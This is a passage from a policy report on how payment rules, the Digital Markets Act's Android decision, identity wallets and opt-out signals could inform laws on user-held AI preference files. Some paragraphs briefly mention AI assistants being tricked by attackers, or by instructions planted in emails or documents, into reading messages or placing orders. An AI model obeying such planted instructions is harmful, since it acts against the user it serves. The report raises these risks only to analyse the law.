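Access also expires unless the customer authenticates again. Banks originally had to ask a customer like Ana to do this at least every 90 days, and some asked more often. An amendment that took effect in July 2023 extended the period to 180 days and stopped banks from asking sooner without evidence of fraud. Between authentications, the app can see her balance and her last 90 days of transactions.

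If Ana later uses a payment initiation service to buy a 40-euro pair of shoes, she normally has to authenticate that payment. The bank generates a code that works only for 40 euros and that shop. The payment company cannot hold her money or change the amount or the recipient. The bank has to process the order with the same speed, priority and charges as one she places directly.

### No contract, no fee and a fallback

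PSD2 does not let a bank make access depend on a contract. Otherwise, a bank could refuse to sign, or it could set terms that no small company could afford. The rule also made access free because, as the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains, banks could not in practice charge companies with which they had no contract. A bank can still refuse an app over justified and documented concerns about fraud or unauthorised access, but it has to report the refusal to its supervisor.

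Banks can build a dedicated interface for apps, usually an API, or let apps use an adapted version of the customer's online banking. If a dedicated interface fails, the bank must admit apps through the customer's interface until the dedicated one works again. An app can presume a failure when five consecutive requests each go unanswered for more than 30 seconds. When using the fallback, the app must still identify itself, keep a record of what it reads and be able to justify the use to its supervisor.

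A national supervisor can exempt a bank from providing the fallback if the dedicated interface works well and companies have used it widely for at least three months. The supervisor must withdraw the exemption if the bank fails to meet the conditions for more than two weeks in a row. Rules like these are possible because a supervisor can measure whether an interface responds. A test of whether an assistant has followed the instruction "Answer briefly" would be much harder to write.

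### One standard in the UK, several in the EU

The UK adopted PSD2 while it was still an EU member, but its Competition and Markets Authority went further. After investigating weak competition between banks, it issued the Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017, which required the nine largest current-account providers in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to use one common API standard. They also had to pay for a separate body to develop the standard, under a trustee whom the authority approved.

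The EU told banks to follow recognised standards and publish their specifications, but it did not choose an API. Groups of banks and payment companies wrote several API standards. The Berlin Group's standard spread through Germany and many other countries, while France had STET and Poland had PolishAPI. Banks also implemented the same standard in different ways. Many app makers therefore pay an intermediary to maintain the connections to thousands of banks.

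The two approaches suit different kinds of AI mandate. A regulator could plausibly order a few large assistant providers to fund and adopt one file format, as the UK did with its nine banks. The control argument supports a rule for every provider. Such a rule would probably need a common format even more, because each small company would otherwise have to support several, but small companies would have less money and fewer staff to help design it.

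### What the successor rules change

The EU is replacing PSD2 with two laws. The third Payment Services Directive (PSD3) will mainly cover the licensing and supervision of payment companies, and the Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will cover users' rights, authentication and open banking, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas each state had to write PSD2 into its own law, and the resulting laws differed.

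Neither law is in force yet. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on the texts in November 2025, and the Council adopted both on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). Parliament still had to hold its second-reading vote, and the chair of its economic committee had said she would recommend accepting the texts unamended. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026) does not list the package among the highlights of the late-November session. PSD2 applies until the new laws replace it.

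The agreed text of the PSR keeps free access without a contract. It also keeps the EU's approach to standards, since banks may use any widely recognised one that is secure enough. The main changes are:

- Banks must generally provide a dedicated interface that performs at least as well as their own online banking. Supervisors can exempt some, such as very small ones.
- Apps must never read accounts without identifying themselves, a practice known as screen scraping.
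- Banks cannot use fraud prevention or privacy law as a general reason to restrict apps. They have to justify each restriction by the facts of the case.
- Banks must give customers who use these services a dashboard of the permissions they have granted.

On the dashboard, Ana would see which companies can read her accounts, which categories of data they receive and for what purpose. She could withdraw a permission or restore one she had withdrawn, and the bank would have to tell the app promptly. The bank could not use wording that puts her off the apps or encourage her to withdraw permissions. It would have to warn her, in standard terms, that cutting off an app might have consequences under her contract with the app's maker.

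The dashboard is the closest thing in these payment laws to a permission file, because a person can change an entry and companies have to act on it. But Ana's bank keeps it, so if she has two banks, she has a separate dashboard at each. She cannot use it to authorise an app for the first time, and one-off payments do not appear on it. It also lists only permissions she has given to other companies, so she could not use it to limit what the bank itself does.

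### The abandoned extension to other financial data

These rules do not cover investments, insurance, pensions, or savings accounts that cannot send money to other people. In 2023 the Commission proposed a Financial Data Access Regulation (FIDA) to let customers share data from such products. In November 2026 it announced plans to withdraw the proposal. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) gives lack of support in Parliament and the Council as the general reason for its withdrawals.

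Banks and insurers had objected to the cost. IT Finanzmagazin's *EU will bei FIDA den Stecker ziehen* (2026) quotes the head of the German insurers' association, who called the planned infrastructure expensive and said no customer had asked for it. A German association of cooperative banks argued that FIDA would have given large non-European technology companies access to Europeans' financial data. The banks' association prefers an industry interface that companies join by contract.

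Nolan (2026), in *AI's Back Door to Finance*, expects the opposite effect on competition. He argues that a global technology platform can get data through commercial deals with banks and insurers, while a small European company may struggle to get any without a legal right. Both concerns are reasonable, since a general right would give large platforms access too. But large platforms need that right least, so withdrawing it probably hurts small companies more.

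Nolan also cites a Commission forecast, made before assistants could act on this data, that opening it could bring annual benefits of €4.6 billion to €12.4 billion. The political history may matter more for a mandate on AI. More than eight years after PSD2 took effect, EU lawmakers could not agree to extend its approach to pensions and insurance, which are much more like bank accounts than an assistant's memory is.

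### What carries over to AI assistants

Under a scheme like PSD2, an AI company can be the outsider that receives data. In November 2026, for example, Perplexity and the US financial-data company Plaid brought AI analysis of people's accounts to 17 European countries. An AI company can also be in the bank's position and have to give others access to what it holds, such as its memory of a user. Supporters of a mandate on AI providers usually have the bank's role in mind.

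A licence requirement would also suit a duty to give access, because somebody should check a company before it can read years of a person's conversations. It would leave gaps, though, because the PSR's text allows a licensed account information provider to pass data to another company that serves the customer. Nolan warns that AI companies may not always face the same obligations as licensed financial firms. A licence makes less sense for a user-held file, because Ana would be giving a provider her own instructions without extracting anyone's data.

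PSD2's time-limited consent would also carry over to assistants. Ana could let a new assistant read her old one's memory for 180 days and see that permission on a dashboard. She would have to renew her consent for continuous access, but not for a one-off import.

PSD2's narrow range of data is harder to copy for AI assistants. A bank transaction has an amount, a date and a recipient, and PSD2 covers only payment accounts. Lawmakers could define similar categories for AI, perhaps letting users share custom instructions, saved memories and chat history separately. But one chat could reveal a heart condition, a salary and a friend's divorce, so permission to read chat history would be much broader than permission to read a balance.

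PSD2 offers little guidance on the duty to obey. Most of its rules about respecting a customer's wishes bind the app, which must stay within the accounts and service the customer chose. The bank must hand over its records and carry out particular payment orders. Ana cannot use PSD2 to make her bank write shorter letters or stop analysing her spending, which would be the nearest equivalents of lines 1 and 8 of the example file.

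Line 6, "Never spend more than 50 euros without asking", is the best test because banks already deal with spending. To protect Ana, strong customer authentication requires her to confirm most online payments, whatever she would prefer. The delegated regulation lets banks skip it in some cases, including many remote payments of up to 30 euros, but the bank decides whether to use this exemption, and Ana cannot raise the threshold to 50 euros. PSD2 also allows a customer and a bank to agree on spending limits for a payment instrument, such as a card, but does not oblige the bank to offer them.

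The UK came closer in 2021, when its competition authority required the same nine banks to support variable recurring payments for moving money between a customer's own accounts. The customer authenticates once and approves a maximum for each payment and for each period, such as a month. The payment company can then make payments without asking again, and the bank rejects any that exceed the limits. The bank enforces the customer's standing instruction, but against another company, and the instruction consists of numbers in fixed fields. Under the PSR's text, such payments remain a "premium" service that EU banks may choose to offer and charge for.

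## What the Digital Markets Act makes gatekeepers open, including Android for rival assistants

Unlike PSD2, which covers every bank that offers online payment accounts, the Digital Markets Act binds only gatekeepers, and only for their designated services, which include Android. In July 2026 the Commission told Google which parts of Android it must open to assistants that compete with Gemini, the Act's most direct intervention in AI assistants so far.

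### Designation

At the end of 2025 the gatekeepers were Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, according to the European Commission's annual report on the DMA. These seven companies provided 23 designated services. The Commission designated Google's services, including Search, Android, Chrome, Maps and YouTube, in September 2023, and Google has had to comply with the DMA since 7 March 2024.

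Gemini is not on that list, so the Act's duty to export data covers people's Google searches but not what Gemini remembers about them.

### Article 6(9): continuous export of user data

Under Article 6(9), people can take their data out of a designated service free of charge and in real time. They can download it themselves or authorise another company to collect it through an API. The data includes posts and likes on Facebook, purchases on Amazon and searches on Google.

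Suppose Ana, the bank customer in Madrid, wants a new assistant to learn from her Google searches. She can authorise the assistant's maker to collect her search history, and one request can also cover future searches, with new data arriving daily, weekly or monthly. According to the European Commission's staff document, Meta lets users choose the destination and frequency of transfers and a period of up to three years. Under PSD2, Ana would have to authenticate again every 180 days.

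The start-up Fabric already uses these APIs to collect people's data and turn it into context they can share selectively with AI agents. Services like this are still rare, since only around 40 outside companies had connected to the gatekeepers' APIs by April 2026.

Article 6(9) creates a strong duty to export, because gatekeepers must keep providing the data. However, it covers records of what people did, and a search history does not contain instructions such as "Answer briefly". An assistant would have to infer Ana's preferences from her records, so she would lose the main advantage of a file she wrote herself.

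### Article 7: messages between rival services

Article 7 requires a gatekeeper's messaging service to work with smaller ones that ask. So far it applies only to Meta, for WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta must publish a "reference offer" with the technical details and terms, so that a small company can see in advance what it would have to do. The requirement covered one-to-one messages first, group chats had to follow within two years of designation, and voice and video calls must follow within four, by September 2027.

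In November 2025, two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched services that connect to WhatsApp. Someone using BirdyChat can write to a friend on WhatsApp without opening a WhatsApp account.

Article 7 is the closest the DMA comes to a duty to accept, because it requires WhatsApp to deliver messages written on other services. But WhatsApp only has to display those messages, whereas an assistant that received Ana's preference file would have to interpret it and change its behaviour. Article 7 offers no model for that.

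### Article 6(7): access to operating-system features

Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to open the features of their operating systems and virtual assistants to rival products. So far it binds only the makers of four operating systems: iOS, iPadOS, Android, and Windows for PCs. Microsoft, for example, now lets other companies' services use the Copilot button on Windows PCs, which launches Microsoft's own assistant.

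The article's exception lets a gatekeeper take measures to stop interoperability from compromising the integrity of its system, but they must be "strictly necessary and proportionate", and the gatekeeper has to justify them. The main dispute about the Android decision is over how much this exception permits.

A short legal duty like this leaves room for dispute, so the Commission can adopt a specification decision that sets out how one gatekeeper must comply. The procedure takes six months. Within three months, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and publishes draft measures for comment, according to the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*. The final decision is binding, but it does not find that the company broke the law and it carries no fine.

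The Commission imposes fines in separate proceedings. A week after the Android decision, it fined Alphabet 430 million euros over Google Play's rules on how app developers may direct customers to offers elsewhere (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission fined Alphabet EUR 430 million*).

The Commission issued its first specification decisions under Article 6(7) in March 2025, both addressed to Apple. One governs how Apple handles developers' requests for interoperability. The other requires Apple to open nine iPhone features to connected devices such as other companies' headphones and watches. By December 2025 Apple had opened several, including quick pairing with nearby devices and high-bandwidth Wi-Fi connections. Others, including automatic audio switching, were due in 2026.

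*All for One and One for None*, a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary on the Android draft, reports that the Commission set explicit figures for delay and bandwidth for the Wi-Fi feature. These can be tested, like the 30-second rule for banks' interfaces. The commentary found fewer such measures in the Android draft and suggests that AI performance may be harder to specify in numbers.

### The eleven Android features

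About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. The decision of 16 July 2026 covers eleven features, many of which Google had reserved for Gemini. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, an official question-and-answer page, sorts them into four groups: invocation (how the user starts the assistant), context (what it can know), actions (what it can do) and resources (the computing it can use). The last column of the table below shows where Google may require certification first.

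| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Open when the user holds the button, and use what is on the screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Respond to a spoken word, even with the display off | No |
| Context | Central access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and agree to share, without connecting to each app | Yes |
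| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Make unprompted suggestions, such as showing a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Carry out tasks that apps offer, such as "send a message" or "schedule a meeting" | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate virtual window, imitating a person | Yes |
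| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Built-in models | Use the AI models that come with Android, with the same performance as Google's services get | No |
| Resources | Own models | Install and run its own models on the phone under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

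A single request can need features from all four groups. Suppose Ana is cooking and asks a rival assistant to order the items on her shopping list. The wake word lets her speak to it while her hands are full. The assistant reads the list in her notes app, opens the supermarket's app in a virtual window and adds each item to the basket. Background execution keeps the task going after the screen turns off. If Google withheld any of these features, Ana would probably go back to Gemini.

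Google has to provide all eleven features free of charge and on every manufacturer's Android devices. The features have to work as well for rivals as for Google, without extra steps for the user, and Google cannot reserve them for the user's default assistant. When Google improves a feature for its own services, rivals must get the improvement at the same time. Manufacturers don't have to add hardware, so a phone without the chip for wake words will not need one.

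Article 6(7) is meant to help companies that compete with gatekeepers in neighbouring markets. Some critics say the Commission is using the designation of one product to reshape the market for another. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, objects in its *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026) that AI services are a "wholly distinct" market from the designated operating system. That is true, but the article is supposed to work across distinct markets, and headphones are just as distinct from iOS.

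### Consent and deadlines

The user decides which assistants to install and which of the features each one may use. Some features, such as searching a notes app's stored data or using its "create a note" function, also require the app maker's permission. Google must make several of its own apps available to rival assistants, including Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Maps and Messages.

On its page, the Commission mentions only the user's consent for screen automation. If the app's maker has no veto, an assistant could operate a shopping app without its owner's agreement, which is what Amazon objects to in Perplexity's browser. Although the decision requires Google to provide the tool, it does not require Amazon to allow its use.

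Google has to include the features in Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until Android 19 and 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Ana could then use one assistant for music and another for work without changing a setting. The draft had proposed deadlines in early 2027, so Gemini will remain the only assistant with full access for several months longer.

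### Google as certifier of its rivals

Because five of the features are sensitive, the Commission allows Google to restrict them to assistants that meet standards for privacy, security and integrity. The standards must be objective and apply equally to everyone, and Google may not add commercial conditions. The scheme has its own timetable:

- By 1 February 2027, Google must publish draft terms, on which the Commission and other companies can comment.
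- By 1 May 2027, it must publish the final terms and begin accepting applications.
- It must then decide each application within four weeks.

A company that applies on the first day should have an answer by the end of May, two months before the features are due. Google must answer within four weeks, but the answer can be a refusal.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this scheme gives Google back some of the control that the DMA was supposed to remove. An assistant relies mostly on the five restricted features to understand a user's situation and act on it, so a rival cannot match Gemini at these tasks until it passes. For example, it might detect its wake word but be unable to send the message that the user dictates.

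The commentary also finds the conditions too vague to check. An assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the dangers of software that acts by itself. Google could make the second condition testable, for example by requiring assistants to resist a published set of attacks at least as well as Gemini does. If it keeps the general wording, Google will decide how much hardening is adequate.

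Independent bodies will also be able to certify assistants, but Google approves those bodies, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google may temporarily suspend an assistant based on a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users immediate harm. According to the commentary, the decision does not specify how strong this evidence must be.

Some of the Android conditions amount to a test of trust, such as having policies for monitoring how well the assistant withstands attacks. In the Apple decision, by contrast, a gatekeeper could not refuse a company just because it did not trust that company. The Commission wrote that deciding who benefits from interoperability "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It also read the integrity exception narrowly, reasoning that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection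 as grounds for restricting access.

According to the commentary, the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers agents riskier than connected devices, and there is a good case for that view. Badly made headphones might drop calls or leak what someone is listening to, but an assistant with all five restricted features could read a person's messages and place orders in their shopping app, and anyone who tricked the assistant could do the same.

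Apple made a similar case against the draft, although it has an interest in the outcome because Article 6(7) also binds iOS. In its consultation response, Apple (2026) warned of privacy and security risks from accidental audio recording, access to data and letting assistants take actions in apps.

The list of restricted features does not fully fit this reasoning. A rival may need certification to change the display's brightness, but not to receive a live feed from the microphone and camera. The Commission instead relies on the user's consent for the feed, under the same conditions as for Google's own services.

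The higher risk justifies a test, but it does not explain why Google should run it. Under PSD2, public supervisors decide which apps qualify, whereas under the Android scheme Google decides, even though it competes with the applicants. The Commission may not have had a better option, since no public authority licenses AI assistants.

It will also be harder for outsiders to see whether Google complies. The draft required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. The final text requires this only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. It also specifies fewer APIs, particularly for wake words and actions, and more often describes the result Google has to achieve. This gives Google room to find a better technical solution, but rivals will need a lot of testing to show whether they get the same results as Gemini, whereas they could check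 a documented API themselves.

### The court challenges

On 28 September 2026, Google asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the Android decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. It is also challenging a decision issued the same day as the Android one, which requires it to share anonymised search data with rivals, including some AI chatbots. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, as saying the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android". Bethell's better-known warning, about "irreversible harm" to privacy, concerns the search data.

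Apple went to court earlier, in 2023, to challenge its designation as a gatekeeper and argue that the interoperability duty in Article 6(7) was unlawful. The General Court dismissed the case on 8 July 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026), but did not decide whether the duty is lawful. PPC Land's *Apple loses App Store and iOS gatekeeper appeal at EU court* explains that a company can challenge a general rule in this way only if the decision it is contesting rests on that rule. Apple's designation rests on Article 3, which sets the conditions for becoming a gatekeeper.

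Apple will get another chance, as Crofts (2026) points out in *EU’s gatekeeper law survives ‘illegality’ attack; Apple will get another swing*. It has also challenged the two specification decisions of March 2025, which do rest on Article 6(7). According to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025), Apple argues that the Commission exceeded its powers, breached the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and made errors in the technical measures. FSFE, which campaigns for free software and supports the Commission in court, described the dispute as still open in its *Legal Corner* in July 2026.

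A ruling for Apple could weaken the basis of the Android decision, since both depend on the same article. But it would have to come soon to help Google, because under EU law, challenging a decision does not suspend it unless the court orders a suspension. Apple's case against its designation took more than two and a half years. At that pace, the court would rule on Google's case after both Android deadlines had passed.

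### The example file on an Android phone

Suppose Ana keeps the eight-line example file on her Android phone and the decision is fully in force. She gains most from line 5, "You may read my calendar", because she can give that access to a rival assistant and refuse it to one she does not trust.

The decision does much less for the other permission lines. Screen automation lets the rival assistant shop for Ana, but Google does not have to build a control that stops it at 50 euros, so line 6 still depends on the assistant to obey it. So does line 7, "Never write to my contacts unasked". Ana can refuse an assistant access to her messaging app, but once she has agreed, the decision does not give her a right to approve each message. The decision does not cover training on chats (line 8).

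Lines 1 to 4 are preferences, and Google could comply with the whole decision without Gemini ever reading them.

Switching assistants could still get Ana's file obeyed. If a small company made an assistant that promised to follow users' own files, the decision would let it use the wake word, the calendar and the shopping app on the same terms as Gemini, provided it passed certification. Without the decision, Ana would have to give up many of the functions that make an assistant useful on a phone in order to switch.

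The decision could also make the file easier to deliver. If a notes app stored it on the phone and agreed to share it, any certified assistant that Ana approved could find it. But the assistant's maker would decide whether to look for the file, and whether to treat line 6 as a limit or just another note.

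## Duties to accept what the user brings: identity wallets and opt-out signals

PSD2 and the DMA mostly make companies hand over data or give others access to their services. Laws on identity wallets and opt-out signals make a company accept something from its user, which is closer to what supporters of user-held files want. Many services in the EU will have to accept an official identity from a phone app. Websites in California and several other US states already have to honor an automatic signal that opts a visitor out of the sale of their data.

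### How an identity wallet works

Using a wallet involves three parties. An issuer, such as a university, vouches for a fact about a person by signing it electronically. The holder keeps the signed fact in the wallet. A relying party, such as an employer, asks for the fact and checks the signature. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014) contains the rules, and Regulation 2024/1183 amended it to create the wallet.

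Suppose Ana wants to join a social network that admits only adults. The network must first register in the member state where it is established and list the data it intends to request. Anyone can look up the entry, and the network may not ask for anything that isn't on its list. When it asks Ana for proof of age, it must identify itself. Once she approves the request, the wallet uses selective disclosure to prove that she is over 18 without sending her name or date of birth.

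A common technique for this uses hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from data and that do not reveal it. The issuer adds a random number to each fact, calculates a hash of each pair and signs the list of hashes. Ana's wallet sends the network one fact, its random number and the signed list, so the other facts stay hidden. The network recalculates the hash. If it is in the list, the issuer vouched for the fact.

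The wallet must also keep a log of the services Ana has dealt with and the data they received. From the same screen, she can ask a company to erase her data or report it to the data protection authority. The log covers every service where she uses the wallet, whereas the dashboard in the new payment rules covers one bank at a time. Privacy groups still want changes. For example, epicenter.works' *eIDAS* (2025) proposes amendments to the registration rules.

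Selective disclosure would suit a preference file. An assistant that plans Ana's dinners could receive "I am vegetarian" without "I have a heart condition".

### Who must accept a wallet

Article 5f sets out three duties to accept:

| Who must accept | When | From |
|---|---|---|
| Public bodies | Their online service requires electronic identification | No separate date |
| Private services, except small companies | A law or contract requires them to use strong authentication, as in banking, energy and telecoms | 36 months after the technical rules took effect, so December 2027 |
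| Very large online platforms | They require users to log in | No separate date |

Platforms must "also accept and facilitate the use of" wallets for logging in. For both platforms and private services, the duty applies "only upon the voluntary request of the user". A platform may receive only the minimum data it needs for the service.

As worded, Article 5f does not cover very large search engines. It refers to very large online platforms under Article 33 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online content. Article 33 covers both platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but it names them separately, and Article 5f mentions only platforms. This makes little difference to ordinary search, which works without logging in, but it could matter for assistants if ChatGPT counts as a search engine.

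For an AI provider within the article's scope, the duty would end once Ana had logged in.

### Rollout in December 2026

Every EU member state is supposed to provide a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. In mid-September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 had done so. Romania has launched an app called ROWallet, according to Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026). Latvia now expects to introduce its wallet in the first half of 2027. Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said it was already clear that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

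The two accounts can both be right. The law requires every wallet to be certified, but the Commission is still developing the certification requirements, so a country can have an app in public use that does not yet meet the full legal standard.

Identity documents are an easy case for a common format, since governments already issue them and largely agree on what goes into them. If identity wallets are still late, a law requiring a standard format for AI preferences would probably need a long transition.

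### What makes acceptance possible

A service can accept a wallet without understanding much about the person who holds it. The wallet supplies a small set of facts in formats that every wallet has to support. A trusted issuer has signed each fact, so the service only has to check the signature.

Ana's instruction "Answer briefly" needs no checking, because she is the only authority on how she wants her answers. The hard part is applying the instruction, and most of the wallet's mechanisms would not help the assistant do that.

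### Could a wallet carry a spending limit?

On paper, it could, because the law defines an attribute as "a characteristic, quality, right or permission" of a person, company or object. A typical permission is one somebody has received, such as a driving licence. Line 6 of the example file, "Never spend more than 50 euros without asking", is instead a limit Ana sets on what somebody else may do for her.

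Ana could sign the file herself. Wallets must offer a free electronic signature of the highest legal grade, so an assistant could check that the file came from her and that nobody had altered it. This would help protect against instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or document. But Article 5f does not oblige a service to act on documents a user has signed, so a provider could verify the signature and still ignore the limit.

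A better design might give the permission to the assistant's maker, since companies can have wallets too. Ana's bank would issue an attestation that the company may spend up to 50 euros per purchase on her behalf, and a shop would check it before selling. Like the Certified Delegation that Zhang and Xu propose, this would depend on shops doing the check, which no law requires. The attestation also doesn't keep track of purchases, so an assistant could split an 80-euro order into two. Ana's bank is better placed to enforce the limit because it sees the payments.

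A wallet could therefore prove that a permission exists and who gave it. Some other law would have to make anybody follow it.

### Do Not Track, a signal with no law behind it

An opt-out signal is much simpler than a wallet, and a company can obey it automatically. Browser makers began adding one called Do Not Track around 2011. If a user switched it on, the browser attached the line "DNT: 1" to every request for a web page.

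Websites did not have to honor Do Not Track, a browser signal asking them not to track the user. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, set up a group of browser makers, advertisers and privacy advocates to agree on how sites should respond. They disagreed about whether a site receiving the signal should stop collecting data or only stop using it to target ads. Microsoft deepened the dispute in 2012 by switching the signal on by default, which let advertisers argue that it no longer expressed a user's choice. The group closed in 2019 without finishing a standard.

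California passed a law about Do Not Track in 2013, but it only required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal. A site could comply by stating that it ignored it.

### How Global Privacy Control gained legal force

A group of researchers, browser makers and publishers launched Global Privacy Control (GPC) in 2020. It works almost the same way as Do Not Track, with the browser adding the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests. Hardly any websites had adopted it by early 2021.

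The difference was that California already had a law to attach the signal to. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to opt out of having their personal data sold, or shared for targeted advertising. It covers businesses that have annual revenue of at least $25 million, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 Californians, or make at least half their revenue from such sales.

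According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), section 7025 of the state's privacy rules makes a business handle an opt-out signal as a genuine request from the visitor not to sell or share their data. The request covers the browser or device that sent the signal and any profile linked to that device. It also covers the person if the business knows who they are.

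If a Californian once let a shop sell their data and now sends an opt-out signal, the shop must follow the signal, but it may point out the conflict and let the person choose again. A law on preference files would need a similar rule for when the file contradicts a setting in the user's account.

Other states followed. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating Global Privacy Control’s Not-So-Simple Implementation* counted ten that would require websites to honour GPC or a similar signal before the end of 2025. Since January 2026, California has also required websites to confirm to visitors that they have honoured the signal. In *GPC Opt Out*, web designer Grigsby (2026) finds many of these confirmations so confusing that he wonders whether the confusion is deliberate.

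On 4 December 2026 the California agency, now called CalPrivacy (2026), proposed changing the rules to name GPC expressly and to require businesses to honour a signal before they load trackers that sell or share data. It is taking comments until 20 January 2027.

### Penalties

California has enforced the duty against several well-known companies, usually along with other privacy violations:

- Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 for ignoring GPC, according to Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured*.
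- Disney paid $2.75 million in February 2026. It had honoured the signal only on the device that sent it and not across the customer's account, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) explains.
- PlayOn Sports, which sells tickets for school sports, had to pay $1.1 million in early 2026. One of the agency's findings was that it failed to recognise opt-out signals, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).
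- Polaris, a vehicle maker, agreed to pay $910,986, partly over ignored browser signals. The joint investigation also led to Minnesota's first action under its own privacy law, according to De La Torre (2026), in *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*.
- Hertz agreed in November 2026 to pay $1.55 million over claims that it had failed to process signals and had made opting out needlessly hard.

These penalties total about $7.5 million over four years, which is small for companies of this size. The orders that come with them may matter more. According to CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026), Hertz must test every quarter whether opting out works on different browsers and phones, and must publish how many of its opt-out requests came from signals. In a separate privacy case, the agency ordered the clothing retailer Filson to stop selling device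 data to advertising companies or sharing it with them until it can certify that it complies.

Companies also cannot blame their contractors. Lara Kehoe Hoffman, the agency's acting head of enforcement, said, "Companies cannot ignore those choices or shift responsibility to others." The same issue would arise if an AI provider passed a user's request to another company's model or shopping tool.

### How many websites obey

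The law made a clear difference at first. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) reports that 235 of the top 25,000 websites honoured GPC in November 2022, and 715 did in January 2023, when an amended version of California's law took effect. By November 2023 the number had risen only to 814. Many of the other sites may not have been subject to the law, so the increase in January is better evidence of its effect than the total. However, some sites removed their "do not sell" links, and most of those offered no other way to opt out.

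Later studies look at how a site records a visitor's choice. Many American sites store it in a short text that advertising companies can read. In the older format, the third character records whether the visitor has opted out, so "1YYN" describes a visitor who has. Researchers can load a page with GPC on and see whether that character changes.

Slightly under half of the relevant sites record an opt-out when they receive a Global Privacy Control (GPC) signal. Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, examined sites that showed evidence of selling or sharing data and kept at least one record of visitors' opt-out status. Of these, 44% opted visitors out in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024. Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 popular sites from California with GPC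 on. The opt-out was recorded by 46.6% of sites using the older format for these records and 47.2% of those using its replacement.

Recording an opt-out also doesn't ensure that sites and advertisers act on it. Among the sites in Aziz and Wilson's study that used either format, over half loaded fewer advertising files after an opt-out, but almost none stopped loading them altogether. Only 5–7% stopped loading tracking pixels, invisible images that let another company record the visit. In a crawl without any opt-out, 82.7% of advertising companies received no record in either format, so many would probably never learn of a visitor's choice.

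Some of these transfers may be legal, because a site can keep sending data to a "service provider" whose contract forbids it to sell the data or use it for its own purposes. Those contracts are private, so researchers cannot tell which transfers break the law. A commercial audit by webXray also found that most popular sites still track people who opt out, but its results need similar caution because the firm sells its tool to lawyers who sue over privacy violations.

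It is too early to judge whether the penalties have worked, because Aziz and Wilson tested GPC in August 2025, before four of the five settlements and fines above. But the flat results suggest that about half of sites comply with a legal duty that is only occasionally enforced.

### Making browsers send the signal

An opt-out signal helps only people whose browsers can send it. Some browsers, such as Firefox and Brave, have offered GPC for years, while users of other browsers have needed an extension. California's AB 566, the Opt Me Out Act, takes effect in January 2027 and requires browsers to include an easy-to-use setting that sends an opt-out signal.

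California will then require both that browsers send the signal and that websites obey it. Most proposals for user-held files focus on the AI provider and don't say who would supply the tool for writing the file. A phone's operating system would be the obvious place for it.

### The European proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. A new Article 88b of the General Data Protection Regulation would have required websites to accept machine-readable signals that consent to or refuse data use, and browser makers to give people a way to send them. The aim was to replace many cookie banners.

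The member states removed the article from their version on 18 June 2026, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026). *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners"; Dachwitz, 2026) attributes the removal to intensive lobbying. The Council's negotiating position, adopted on 21 October, would make a site wait four months after a refusal before asking for consent again, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026).

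Parliament could still restore the article. Nineteen organisations, businesses and academics asked for this in an *Open Letter* published by noyb, an Austrian privacy group. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), but its political groups were still far apart in October.

The coalition wants binding signals that are specific to each company and purpose, so that a person could, for example, let a newspaper measure its audience but not show them targeted ads. These signals would express people's wishes better than GPC does, but websites would have more to interpret and regulators would have more to check.

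### What made the signal enforceable

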